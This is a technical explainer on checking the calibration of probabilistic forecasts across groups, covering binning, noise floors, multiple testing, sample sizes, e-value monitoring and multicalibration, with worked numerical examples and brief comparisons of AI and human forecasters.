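*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that even perfect sales forecasts look too low when we evaluate them only on a shop's best-selling items.

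Suppose half of a shop's items sell 2 units a day on average and the other half sell 6. Each item's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The forecaster knows each item's average and uses it as the forecast. The table groups the items by how many units they sold on one day.

| Units sold | Mean forecast for those items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 4.39 |
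| 6 | 5.72 |
| 10 | 6.00 |

Items with a forecast of 2 units a day sell 2 on average, and those with a forecast of 6 sell 6, so grouping by forecast shows no bias. Grouping by actual sales makes the same forecasts look too low for items that sold 10 units and too high for those that sold none. An item that sold 10 was almost certainly one that averages 6 a day and had a good day, so 6 was the right forecast for it. Items that sold nothing always look over-forecast because a forecast of average sales can't be below zero.

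Tichy warns that evaluating forecasts only after certain outcomes also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after financial crises has an incentive to predict them constantly. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that restricting evaluation to extreme outcomes discredits even the most skilful forecasts when the outcomes are hard to predict. Conditioning on the forecast does not cause this problem.

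People who care about floods or price spikes still need to know whether forecasts are reliable for those events. Selecting the extreme outcomes and computing the ordinary PIT does not work. If every outcome in the selection lies in the top tenth of its forecast, every PIT is above 0.9, even when the forecasts are perfect. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, instead truncate each forecast to the range of interest before computing the PIT. For a range from a to b, the truncated PIT is

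(F(y) − F(a)) / (F(b) − F(a)).

If the range is the top tenth of the forecast, F(a) is 0.9 and F(b) is 1, so an outcome with an ordinary PIT of 0.95 has a truncated PIT of 0.5. When the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the truncated PIT values of the outcomes in the range are uniform between 0 and 1.

The truncated PIT cannot show whether the forecasts gave the range the right total probability, because the division removes that probability. A forecast could give floods a 1% chance when they happen 10% of the time and still describe their severity perfectly. Wessel and Allen therefore also compare the average forecast probability of the range with the share of all outcomes that fall in it.

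They applied both checks to a neural network's forecasts of German electricity prices in 2019 and 2020. Prices fall below zero when generation exceeds demand. The calibration error, a sum of squared gaps between the PIT distribution and the uniform one at ten levels, was only 0.0009 over all hours. For negative prices, with truncated forecasts, it was 0.061. The probability the network gave to negative prices was roughly right, at about 94% of what it should have been, but the network overstated how far below zero they would fall. Recalibrating with the ordinary PIT left the error for negative prices at 0.064, while recalibrating separately within price ranges reduced it to 0.005.

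### Cutting a continuous variable into bins

The usual way to group cases by a continuous variable is to sort them by that variable and cut them into bins with equal numbers of cases. Bins of equal width are an alternative, but some may hold thousands of cases and others only a few.

Errors can cancel out within large bins, while small bins contain too few cases for a reliable estimate. For the mean of z², Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin, with confidence intervals from bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the cases). If the errors have heavy tails, the intervals may need 1,000 cases to reach their stated 95% coverage.

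The number of bins also matters when the result is the share of bins that pass, since ten bins give only a crude estimate. Pernot balances the number of bins against their size by setting the number of bins to the square root of the number of cases. This gives 100 bins of 100 for 10,000 cases, but 50 bins of only 50 for 2,500 cases, so Pernot prefers to use this measure only for data sets of more than 10,000 cases.

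Using too few bins can hide a calibration failure. In the primer, Pernot reanalysed materials data that the original study had divided into 15 bins. Finer bins on a logarithmic uncertainty scale revealed problems that the original diagrams did not always show. For one model, the smallest uncertainties were up to twice as large as they should have been.

Tied uncertainties cause a different problem, because the order of cases in the data file can determine which bin each tied case goes into. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that fits a step function, often gives many cases exactly the same uncertainty. For the set of 13,885 molecular energies, *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (Pernot, 2023) reports only 138 distinct uncertainties, the most common of which belonged to about 1,500 cases. With 50 equal-size bins of about 278 cases, those 1,500 cases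 must occupy at least six bins.

Pernot measured the effect of reordering tied cases using the expected normalized calibration error, which averages the relative gap between reported uncertainty and actual error over the bins. With 50 bins and the original order, the score was 0.063. Sorting the tied cases by the size of their errors raised it to 0.33 without changing any forecast or outcome. This sorting was a deliberate worst case. Random reordering changed the score very little, but it could still change the results of calibration tests. Two tests rejected perfect calibration in the original order, but across 250 random orders, one did not reject it in about 8% and the other did not in 34%.

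A checker can reorder the data many times and report how much the result varies, but reordering until the forecasts pass would be cheating. Another solution is to keep tied cases together and merge any group of fewer than 100 cases with the smaller of its neighbours, until no such group remains. Suppose five successive values have 250, 40, 120, 30 and 400 cases. The group of 40 joins the group of 120, and the group of 30 then joins the resulting group of 160, leaving groups of 250, 190 and 400. The result does not depend on the order of the data, but the checker cannot choose the number of groups. On the molecular energies, this method led to essentially the same conclusions as equal-size bins, with wider error bars.

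Grouping by several features at once usually requires clustering. The k-means algorithm assigns each case to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its cases and repeats until the groups stop changing. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, use k-means by default for scores that compare coverage between groups. They warn that such scores are very sensitive to how the groups are defined and need many cases in each group. K-means groups also depend on the units of the features, because recording weight in grams instead of kilograms makes differences in weight dominate the distances.

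Clustering also becomes less useful as the number of features grows, because close neighbours become scarce. Halving the width of every cluster along all d features takes about 2^d times as many clusters, which is about 1,000 times as many with ten features and about a million times as many with twenty. If each cluster must contain 100 cases, splitting just one cluster this way with ten features takes about 100,000 cases. With less data the clusters stay wide, and errors on quite different inputs can cancel within them.

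### Generating groups without naming them

A checker may not know which combinations of features to examine. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, generate groups automatically by following random paths through a tree of splits:

1. Start with all cases. If a feature has categories with no natural order, such as county, put them in a random order for this path.
2. Pick one feature at random.
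3. Find the median of the distinct values that this feature takes in the current group. Keep either the members below the median or those at or above it, choosing between the two at random.
4. Record the remaining members as a new group and return to step 2. The same feature may come up again.
5. When a group falls below a minimum size, typically about 10, discard it and start a new path from step 1. Stop when there are enough groups.

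The collection includes every group along a path, so it contains both broad and narrow groups. Each split uses the median of the distinct values, so it may divide the cases unevenly. If 900 households have no car, 60 have one and 40 have two, the median of the distinct values 0, 1 and 2 is 1. The split separates the 900 households without a car from the 100 with at least one.

Guy and colleagues tested the method on a survey of 10,680 households in Orange County, California, with a model that predicted whether each household had a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 groups from 233 features. Before recalibration, the worst group came from splits on household income and a survey weight. Afterwards, the worst group was several splits deeper, and its definition involved the language spoken, the sexes of the householders and whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about having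 a telephone. Users can work out where to look from such a description, but not from a cluster number.

The 1,000 groups are still a small sample of the possible groups, since 233 features allow more than 100,000 combinations of two splits. Scores for the smallest groups are also very noisy, so Guy and colleagues adjust each group's score for its expected noise. The score is a Kuiper statistic, which is covered with the other scores for event probabilities.

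Adversarial group calibration, which requires calibration in every sufficiently large subset, seems to avoid the need to choose features. In practice, an evaluator draws many random subsets of a given size, computes the calibration error in each and records the largest. Repeating this for sizes from a small fraction of the data to the full set gives a curve of largest error against group size. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) uses these curves to compare forecasting methods.

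Pernot considered validating on random subsets but decided against it for three reasons. A random subset is unlikely to isolate a local failure, so the results are too optimistic. If a subset looks bad, its members have nothing obvious in common, so the user learns little about the cause. Computing bootstrap intervals for so many subsets also takes a lot of time and yields little information.

The first objection can be put more strongly. Suppose 5,000 prediction intervals miss 500 outcomes. If the checker draws 1,000 random subsets of 500 cases, the worst one will typically have coverage of about 86%. This is true whether the misses are spread evenly or all come from one clinic, because the random draw ignores the inputs. The same holds for PIT values and z-scores. Truly random subsets therefore contain no information about where the failures are, and the curve depends only on the pooled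 results. To find a local failure, the subsets must be formed from the inputs, as the random tree does. (Checks of coverage can also use slices of the feature space or groups by set size, which a later section covers.)

### Fixing the groups before seeing the outcomes

Forming groups after looking at the outcomes is a milder version of grouping by outcome. In the extreme case, a checker could put all the missed outcomes in one group and report zero coverage. Choosing the worst of many reasonable groups has a similar effect. If 100 groups of 100 cases all have a true coverage of 90%, the worst will usually show about 82% by chance. Someone who noticed that group and then thought of a reason to examine it would report a failure that does not exist. Trying several numbers of bins and reporting the one that makes the forecasts look best creates the opposite bias.

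The groups should therefore depend only on information available before the outcomes, such as the inputs and the forecasts. There can be thousands of groups, and an algorithm can choose them at random, but the checker then has to correct for how many there are, as the next section explains.

When the outcomes are the best guide to where a model fails, the checker can search for groups in one part of the data and measure calibration in those groups on the rest, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did with their language models. The chance misses that made a group stand out in the first part then don't affect the measurement. But splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the measurement, so small failures are harder to detect.

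## Telling a real failure from chance

Suppose a model's 90% intervals have a true coverage of 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. On average, 45 of a group's outcomes will fall inside the intervals, but only about 18% of groups will have exactly 45. About one group in eight will have 42 or fewer, which is coverage of 84% or less. A checker who sees 84% coverage in a group needs to know how often chance alone produces a shortfall that large, and how large a real failure must be to be detectable with 50 cases.

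### The noise floor

A common summary score is the average absolute gap between observed and stated coverage across the groups. It isn't zero for perfect intervals. If true coverage is p, observed coverage in a group of n cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.09/50) = 0.042. The average size of a normal deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected score is therefore

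√(2/π) × √(0.09/50) ≈ 0.034.

Perfectly calibrated intervals would still score about 0.034 by chance (the exact binomial value is 0.033). This is the noise floor, so an average coverage error of 3.4 percentage points is not evidence of miscalibration.

For a fixed number of cases, the floor grows with the square root of the number of groups. Putting the same 1,000 cases into five groups of 200 lowers it to 0.017. *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023) derives this growth and shows it in scores for reported standard deviations. With 5,000 simulated cases and perfectly calibrated uncertainties, 36 groups give an average relative gap of about 5%. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the same grouping.

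Collecting more data doesn't lower the floor if the extra cases go into more bins of the same size. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) kept 16 cases in every bin as the data set grew, and the binned error of perfectly calibrated predictions stayed very hard to distinguish from that of miscalibrated ones.

The upward bias comes from taking absolute values, which makes every chance deviation count as error. In an ordinary average, deviations above and below 90% would cancel. A worst-group score is also biased upward, because it picks the group that chance has made look worst. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) makes the same point about scores for how much a model's performance varies between groups, and warns that inflated scores may lead developers to give up more accuracy than necessary to fix the apparent differences.

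Large failures are much less affected. If true coverage is 70% in every group, nearly all the gaps have the same sign, and the average is close to 0.20 however the checker divides the data. The score is misleading mainly for nearly calibrated forecasts, which are the ones people most want to certify.

Squared gaps are easier to correct than absolute ones because noise adds its variance to their expected average. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction for the variance between groups, which it traces to Cochran in 1954, that subtracts the average squared standard error. The same subtraction works for squared gaps from 90%. With 50 cases per group, chance contributes 0.0018. If the average squared gap is 0.0034, the excess is 0.0016, which corresponds to a typical real gap of 0.04. When the result is negative, people usually report zero,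 which brings back a little of the upward bias.

Simulation works for almost any score:

1. Keep the forecasts and the groups as they are.
2. For each case, draw a new hit or miss, with a 90% chance of a hit.
3. Compute the score on the simulated hits and misses.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and see how often the simulated score is at least as large as the real one.

For the 20 groups of 50, the simulated scores average 0.033, and fewer than 5% of them exceed 0.043. An observed score of 0.040 is above that average, but perfect intervals score at least that high about one time in seven.

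For event probabilities, the checker draws each event with its stated probability, and for full distributions, draws each outcome from its forecast. A forecast that consists only of a mean and a standard deviation doesn't specify the shape of the errors, so the simulation needs an extra assumption. Pernot's alternative is to compute the score for many different numbers of bins, plot it against the square root of that number and extend the fitted line back to zero. For the molecular energies discussed earlier, the score was about 5% with 15 bins, but the line met the axis at about 2%. That suggests a small real error under a larger amount of noise. Pernot advises keeping at least 30 cases in each bin and leaving out the smallest numbers of bins, where the points often depart from the line. The confidence interval for the intercept is only approximate, since every point on the plot uses the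 same cases. (Bootstrap intervals for squared z-scores, covered later, are another option.)

### How many cases a group needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a failure of a given size. Suppose 90% intervals really cover 82% of outcomes in one group of n cases, and a checker wants 80% power to detect this with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

If coverage is 90%, the standard deviation of observed coverage is 0.300/√n. The test rejects on the low side when observed coverage is below 0.90 − 1.96 × 0.300/√n. If coverage is really 82%, the standard deviation is √(0.82 × 0.18)/√n = 0.384/√n, and observed coverage falls below 0.82 + 0.84 × 0.384/√n in 80% of samples. The test has the required power when these two points coincide:

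0.90 − 0.588/√n = 0.82 + 0.323/√n.

This gives √n = 0.911/0.08 = 11.4, so n is about 130. An exact binomial test needs slightly more cases, because counts are whole numbers and its error rate is therefore usually below 5%. With 50 cases, the exact test detects this failure about 40% of the time.

When 20 independent, perfectly calibrated groups are each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at the 0.25% level. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02 and √n to 1.230/0.08 = 15.4, so each group needs about 240 cases. The table gives the same calculation for other failures.

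| True coverage of 90% intervals | Cases needed, one group | Cases needed per group, 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86 | 155 |
| 82% | 130 | 240 |
| 85% | 320 | 580 |
| 88% | 1,860 | 3,480 |

The number of cases needed from each group depends far more on the size of the gap than on the number of groups. Going from one group to 20 slightly less than doubles it, while halving the gap roughly quadruples it. Ordinary sampling also yields few cases from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of patients, getting 240 cases from it means collecting about 12,000 in total.

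A group that passes with few cases may still be badly calibrated. If 45 of 50 outcomes fall inside the prediction intervals, observed coverage is exactly 90%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 79% to 96%. Printing that confidence interval next to every "pass" is worthwhile.

### Overlapping groups and dependent cases

The Bonferroni correction remains valid when groups overlap, but it can be stricter than necessary. Twenty nearly identical groups amount to one test, yet the corrected threshold is still 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Simulation avoids this problem because each simulated hit or miss counts in every group that contains the case, so the simulated worst-group scores reflect the real overlaps. The 95th percentile of those scores is the right threshold.

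When group sizes differ, the checker should first divide each gap by its standard error, as Guy and colleagues do for their score. A 10-point gap is 2.4 standard errors in a group of 50 and 7.5 in a group of 500. Without this step, the smallest groups would nearly always rank worst.

Dependence between cases is more dangerous than overlap, because it makes the tests reject too often. The binomial calculation assumes that misses are independent. Ten scans of the same patient usually violate this assumption, as do forecasts for neighbouring towns in the same storm. Suppose the cases come in clusters of ten, and hits within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of observed coverage is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times the binomial value, so 500 cases carry as much information as 135 independent ones. If a test ignores the clusters, its false-rejection rate will be about 31% instead of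 the intended 5%.

The simplest remedy is to count independent units instead of rows, for instance by using one scan per patient or resampling whole patients in a bootstrap. The simulation recipe also treats cases as independent if it draws each one separately.

### Searching in one part of the data and testing in the other

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, apply the data split described at the end of the previous section to predicted probabilities. They ask whether there is any subgroup for which the predictions are wrong by more than a chosen tolerance. The version that looks for risks that are too low works as follows:

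1. On one part of the data, train several models to predict the residual, meaning the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability plus the tolerance.
2. Sort the remaining cases by predicted residual, largest first.
3. Go down the list and add up the actual residuals, weighting each by its predicted residual. The highest point of the running total, over all the models, is the test statistic.
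4. Simulate outcomes in which every event's true probability equals the prediction plus the tolerance, and recompute the statistic each time. The 95th percentile is the critical value.

If the models identify a badly calibrated subgroup, the total climbs steeply over that part of the list and then levels off or falls, so the position of the peak indicates the subgroup's size. No one has to choose bins, and the search may use any model, since a poor one only reduces statistical power.

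They tried the test on a random forest that predicted one-year mortality from the records of 250,000 hospital patients. With a tolerance of 2.5 points and up to 8,000 test cases, it detected underestimated risks in up to 100% of repetitions, more than five times the rate of the other methods. The underestimates were concentrated among patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. Kernel logistic regression usually found the problem, but random forests were poor at finding another random forest's faults, presumably because the original model had already learned the patterns that random forests can detect.

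Their theory favours putting just enough cases in the first part of the data for the search to work and keeping the rest for the test. Adding candidate models has little effect on power, because their number affects it only through its logarithm. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (2020) warns that if the collection of candidates is too rich for the number of cases in the first part, some will look like failures there by chance, and the checker will use the second part to test one of these chance results.

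*T-Cal* (2022) notes that its split-sample calibration test has a much smaller effective sample size than the version that uses all the data. The running case shows when splitting is worth this cost. If the checker splits the data in half and tests only the most suspicious group, that group needs 130 cases in the second half, or 260 in all. Testing 20 named groups with Bonferroni takes 240 each and can't pick the wrong one. With 1,000 groups, Bonferroni needs about 370. An even split therefore starts to pay at around 40 groups, provided that the search finds the right one. (Cross-validation, which a later section covers, lets every case serve in both roles.)

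### One-sided tests and tolerance margins

People who approve a system for use usually need a decision more than a score. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) combines several established tests into procedures that end in "accept" or "reject".

The basic test counts how many outcomes fall inside their forecast intervals. If the forecasts are calibrated and the cases are independent, this count has a binomial distribution, so the test rejects calibration when the count is too low or too high. Valentin repeats the test at a range of levels, such as 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, with a Bonferroni correction. To check conditional calibration, one groups the cases by reported uncertainty and runs the test in each group. The correction then has to cover every combination of level and group, which makes 200 tests for ten levels and 20 groups.

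Intervals that are too narrow can cause accidents, such as a robot driving off a cliff, whereas overly wide ones waste information. Valentin's one-sided version of the test rejects only when too few outcomes fall inside their intervals. Using the whole 5% significance level on that side reduces the number of cases needed to detect 82% coverage in a single group from 130 to about 105. However, a forecaster can pass by always giving enormous intervals, so the result should be reported with a measure of interval width.

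When forecasts fail the one-sided test, Valentin suggests increasing all the reported variances until the forecasts pass. This makes decisions more cautious, but if only one group failed, it also widens the intervals in groups that were already fine. Passing the test on the same data used to choose the increase also isn't independent confirmation.

With a large sample, the test can reject intervals for errors that few users would care about. If 90% intervals really cover 89%, the two-sided test rejects them 80% of the time with about 7,200 cases, and almost always with more data. Valentin addresses this with a tolerance margin, typically between 1 and 5 points. With a 2-point margin, the test rejects the intervals only if the number of outcomes covered is too low even for 88% coverage. With 7,200 cases, the cut-off is about 87% observed coverage, so intervals that really cover 89% pass almost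 every time.

Valentin presents the margin as a form of equivalence testing, but a standard equivalence test assumes that the difference is too large until the data show otherwise, whereas this test assumes that the forecasts are acceptable. Small samples therefore pass easily. In a group of 50 cases, the one-sided test with a 2-point margin accepts 40 hits, which is 80% coverage. Someone who needs to show that coverage is at least 88% should reverse the test and require the lower confidence limit to exceed 88%. If true coverage is 90%, the reversed test needs about 1,550 cases for an 80% chance of success. It seems the better choice for a safety case, although few groups will be large enough for it.

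### Evidence that can be monitored continuously

An ordinary test requires a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who looks at the results every day and stops at the first p-value below 5% will reject perfect forecasts far more than 5% of the time. E-values allow continuous monitoring. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, so a large value is evidence against calibration.

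For coverage, the checker picks a specific failure to look for, such as 82% instead of 90%. The e-value starts at 1. Each hit multiplies it by 0.82/0.90 = 0.91, and each miss multiplies it by 0.18/0.10 = 1.8. If coverage is really 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1, so the e-value does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If coverage is really 82%, the e-value takes roughly 100 cases to reach 20.

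Whether the monitor detects a failure depends partly on the alternative hypothesis. If the alternative is 50% coverage but actual coverage is 82%, the e-value tends to shrink, and the monitor will probably miss the failure.

E-values from different groups can be averaged, even when the groups overlap, and Valentin describes this as removing the need for a multiple-testing correction. But averaging still delays detection when only one group fails. If one group out of 20 fails and the e-values of the others are near zero, the failing group has to reach 400 before the average reaches 20. That takes about 200 cases, instead of the 100 the group would need to reach 20 on its own.

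*Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) splits the data in half at random 1,000 times and averages the resulting statistics, so the conclusion depends less on the luck of a single split.

### What the weather and robot examples found

Valentin's weather example has 365 forecasts of the daily high temperature at one station in 2016, each a normal distribution based on the previous 30 days. A two-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform one, rejected calibration with a p-value of 0.001 because the predicted means were slightly biased. A one-sided version that considers only the coverage of central intervals accepted the same forecasts, with or without a 2-point margin. The binomial tests at 18 levels accepted them only with the margin.

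Valentin concludes that the intervals are wide enough to within 2%, but the numbers support a weaker claim. With 365 cases and 18 levels, the binomial test rejects 90% intervals only if observed coverage is below about 85%, or about 83% with the margin. The one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test allows a shortfall of 6.4 points even without a margin. Since the intervals failed the binomial test at several of the higher levels, coverage there was probably several points too low, which is more than a trivial deviation exposed by a large sample.

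Valentin also says the one-sided test effectively cannot detect bias, which is true of small biases. If the mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the coverage of a 90% interval barely changes, but if it is off by half a standard deviation, coverage falls to 86%.

The conditional check divided the days by reported uncertainty into three bins of about 122 days each, and all three passed. With the margin and the correction for 18 levels, however, the check has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting, in a bin that size, that 90% intervals have 82% coverage. Continuous monitoring of the 90% intervals would have raised an alarm between day 100 and day 150, when the e-value passed 20 after a run of misses. The e-value later fell back, and the tests on the full year partly average out those misses.

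In the robot example, a program estimates a robot's position from noisy distance measurements but doesn't account for a steady drift in the robot's motion. Valentin ran the program for 500 steps, 20 times at each of three drift strengths, and used an e-value to monitor its 90% intervals.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | – |
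| Baseline | 3 of 20 | 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | 143 |

The monitor responds to larger errors more often and sooner, but it missed the largest drift in more than half the runs.

The main advantage of e-values is that one can check them at any time. Valentin prefers them here mainly because successive positions are strongly dependent, but that is a weaker reason. The e-value is valid if coverage is 90% at every step given all the earlier hits and misses. Under that condition the hits are independent, so the ordinary binomial test is valid too. The condition is also doubtful for this robot, because the program never learns the robot's true position. Even an ideal program that is wrong at one step will probably still be wrong at the next.

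### A forecaster with 300 questions

Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% forecast on each of 300 resolved questions, 30 in each of ten topics. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the share of events that happen in one topic has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/30) = 0.084, and its 95% range is about 54% to 86%.

By chance alone, the average gap across the ten topics is then about 7 points, and the largest is typically about 15. A table of results by topic would seem to show strengths and weaknesses even if there were none. After a Bonferroni correction for ten topics, a test has 80% power to detect overconfidence only if events forecast at 70% happen no more than about 39% of the time. Estimating the frequency in one topic to within 5 points takes about 320 questions forecast at 70% in that topic.

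Real forecasts are spread between 0 and 100%, which leaves only a few questions per topic at each stated probability. The checker can compare the number of events in a topic with the sum of the stated probabilities, but errors at high and low probabilities may cancel out. Questions in one topic also tend to share causes. If ten of the 30 political questions depend on the same election, the uncertainty is larger than it would be for 30 independent questions. With 300 questions, it is more sensible to use two or three broad groups, named in advance. With two groups of 150, the range narrows to about 7 points either way.

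Recent comparisons of AI systems and people use samples of this size. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that in a test about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event occurs. Performance can evidently depend on the type of question, so it would be useful to check calibration by type.

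In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on 99 shared questions. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question on a relative accuracy score, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would take roughly 1,650 questions if scores varied as much as they did in this sample. In the summer tournament, the gap was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

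The spring questions included 63 yes-or-no, 21 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. The bots scored 2.51 points below the professionals on the yes-or-no questions, 5.02 below on multiple choice and 3.47 above on the numeric ones, but Metaculus warns readers not to give these differences much credence. They also measure only relative accuracy, so they don't show whether either team was calibrated on any type of question. Even if all 63 yes-or-no forecasts had been 70%, chance could have moved the observed frequency 11 points either way.

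ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and places a new system on its preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its questions have been resolved. In July 2026, the difference in accuracy between the leading system and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.41). With 225 forecasts of 70%, the overall frequency of the outcome could be estimated to within 6 percentage points, but if the questions were split evenly into ten topics, the estimate for each topic would be accurate only to within 19 points.

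## Checking predicted probabilities of events across groups

The usual score for predicted probabilities is the expected calibration error (ECE). Computing it involves sorting the cases into bins by predicted probability, often ten or fifteen bins, and finding the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of cases in which the event happened. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For a classifier with many classes, people usually apply the ECE to the model's confidence in its top class, and the event is that this class is correct.

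Suppose a model gives everyone in two equally large groups a 50% chance of some event, which then happens to 60% of group A and 40% of group B. All the cases fall into one bin, and the event happens to half of them, so the overall ECE is 0. But the ECE within each group is 0.1.

If the groups don't overlap and use the same bins, the size-weighted average of their ECEs is never below the overall ECE, because pooling the groups can only cancel gaps between predicted and observed rates. But splitting the data also leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases the ECE due to sampling noise. If 10,000 cases are divided evenly among 20 groups and ten bins, each bin within a group has 50 cases, and a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 in every group.

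### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Multicalibration, the requirement from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues described earlier, extends this check to every group in a stated collection. For a group g and a stated probability v, let

B(g, v) = E[ 1{x in g} · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v) ],

where p(x) is the prediction and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) adds up the absolute values |B(g, v)| over all stated probabilities and takes the largest sum over the groups as the multicalibration error.

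Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction in each group equal the group's event rate, so it takes much less data to check. When the probabilities are near 50%, the event rate in a group of 500 is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, but if the group is divided into ten bins, each bin's rate is accurate only to within about 14 points.

A model can satisfy multiaccuracy and be calibrated overall, yet be wrong at every stated probability in every group. The table shows event rates for such a model, with equal numbers of cases in the four group cells.

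| Stated probability | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overall reliability diagram is perfect and both group averages are right, but each group's ECE is 0.1. The model is overconfident for A and underconfident for B. Someone who checks only the overall diagram and the group averages, which is a common routine, would miss this. (The combination has a name, calibrated multiaccuracy, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) studies how many cases a learner needs to achieve it.)

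### Weighting errors by group size

B(g, v) averages over the whole population, so each group's error is weighted by the group's size. If a group contains 1% of patients and every prediction for them is 40 percentage points too low, the error within the group is 0.4 but the weighted error is only 0.004. A weighted error of at most ε guarantees an error of at most ε/w within a group that makes up a share w of the data. When w is smaller than ε, this bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

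The alternative is to normalize, measuring the error within each group regardless of its size. This reveals the failure in the small group, but makes the error estimates for small groups very noisy. In a group of ten cases with perfect 50% predictions, the observed frequency differs from the prediction by 0.12 on average by chance, and the worst of 200 such groups is typically off by 0.4. If the checker reports only the worst group, a real error of 0.1 in a group of 5,000 goes unnoticed.

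Weighting errors by group size therefore hides severe failures in small groups, but normalizing them hides moderate failures in large ones. It seems best to report each group's normalized error with its size and a confidence interval, and to use a size-weighted score only for summaries.

Reporting only the largest cell can also hide errors. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) weights the gap in each cell, meaning each combination of group and bin, by the cell's share of the data and reports the largest result. If a group contains half the data and has a gap of 0.1 in each of ten equally full bins, its weighted gaps add up to 0.05, but the largest is only 0.005.

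Their benchmark simulates tasks such as predicting loan defaults, so the true probability of every case is known. The loan task used 45 groups and a peer review task used 53, each in addition to the whole population. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error at every sample size because of the noise floor.

Sometimes the checker doesn't have an outcome for every case. A hospital may have one sample of confirmed cancer patients and another of people whose status is unknown. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that these two samples are enough to estimate the weighted error if the overall disease rate is known. Suppose the rate is 10%, and 30% of the confirmed patients fall in a certain cell (one group and one bin). Then 3% of all people have the disease and fall in that cell. If 5% of the unlabelled sample falls in the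 cell, with an average prediction of 0.4, the predicted figure is 2%. The weighted error is 0.01, and the true rate within the cell is 0.6 instead of 0.4. An error in the assumed disease rate carries over into the result.

For a finite list of groups and bins, their bound on the estimation error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of cells. Going from 100 groups to 10,000, with ten bins each, raises it by about 27%. The bound grows this slowly because it applies to the size-weighted error, which gives little weight to noisy small groups.

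### How many cases multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about ε⁻³ cases are necessary and sufficient to learn a predictor with a multicalibration error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as a power of 1/ε. The original algorithm from 2017 needed about ε⁻⁷ cases, and methods from 2022 and 2023 reduced this to ε⁻⁴.

An exponent of 3 means that halving the error takes about eight times as many cases, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about a thousand times as many. For overall calibration alone, the exponent is 2, so the same reductions take four times and a hundred times as many. This exponent is lower because always predicting the overall event rate is calibrated, and doing so requires estimating only one rate. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it can't be used to calculate how many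 cases a particular target requires.

The proof of the lower bound uses about 1/ε different inputs, each with its own event probability, and groups chosen so that errors at different inputs cannot cancel out. A predictor with a small error in all those groups must therefore be nearly right at every input. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about ε⁻² cases, so estimating all of them takes about ε⁻³, which gives the bound its third power.

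The exponent stays at 2 when the number of groups is fixed. For example, three overlapping groups divide the population into at most eight parts, according to which groups each person belongs to, and predicting the observed rate in each part is enough. But the number of parts can double with each added group, so this works only when there are few groups.

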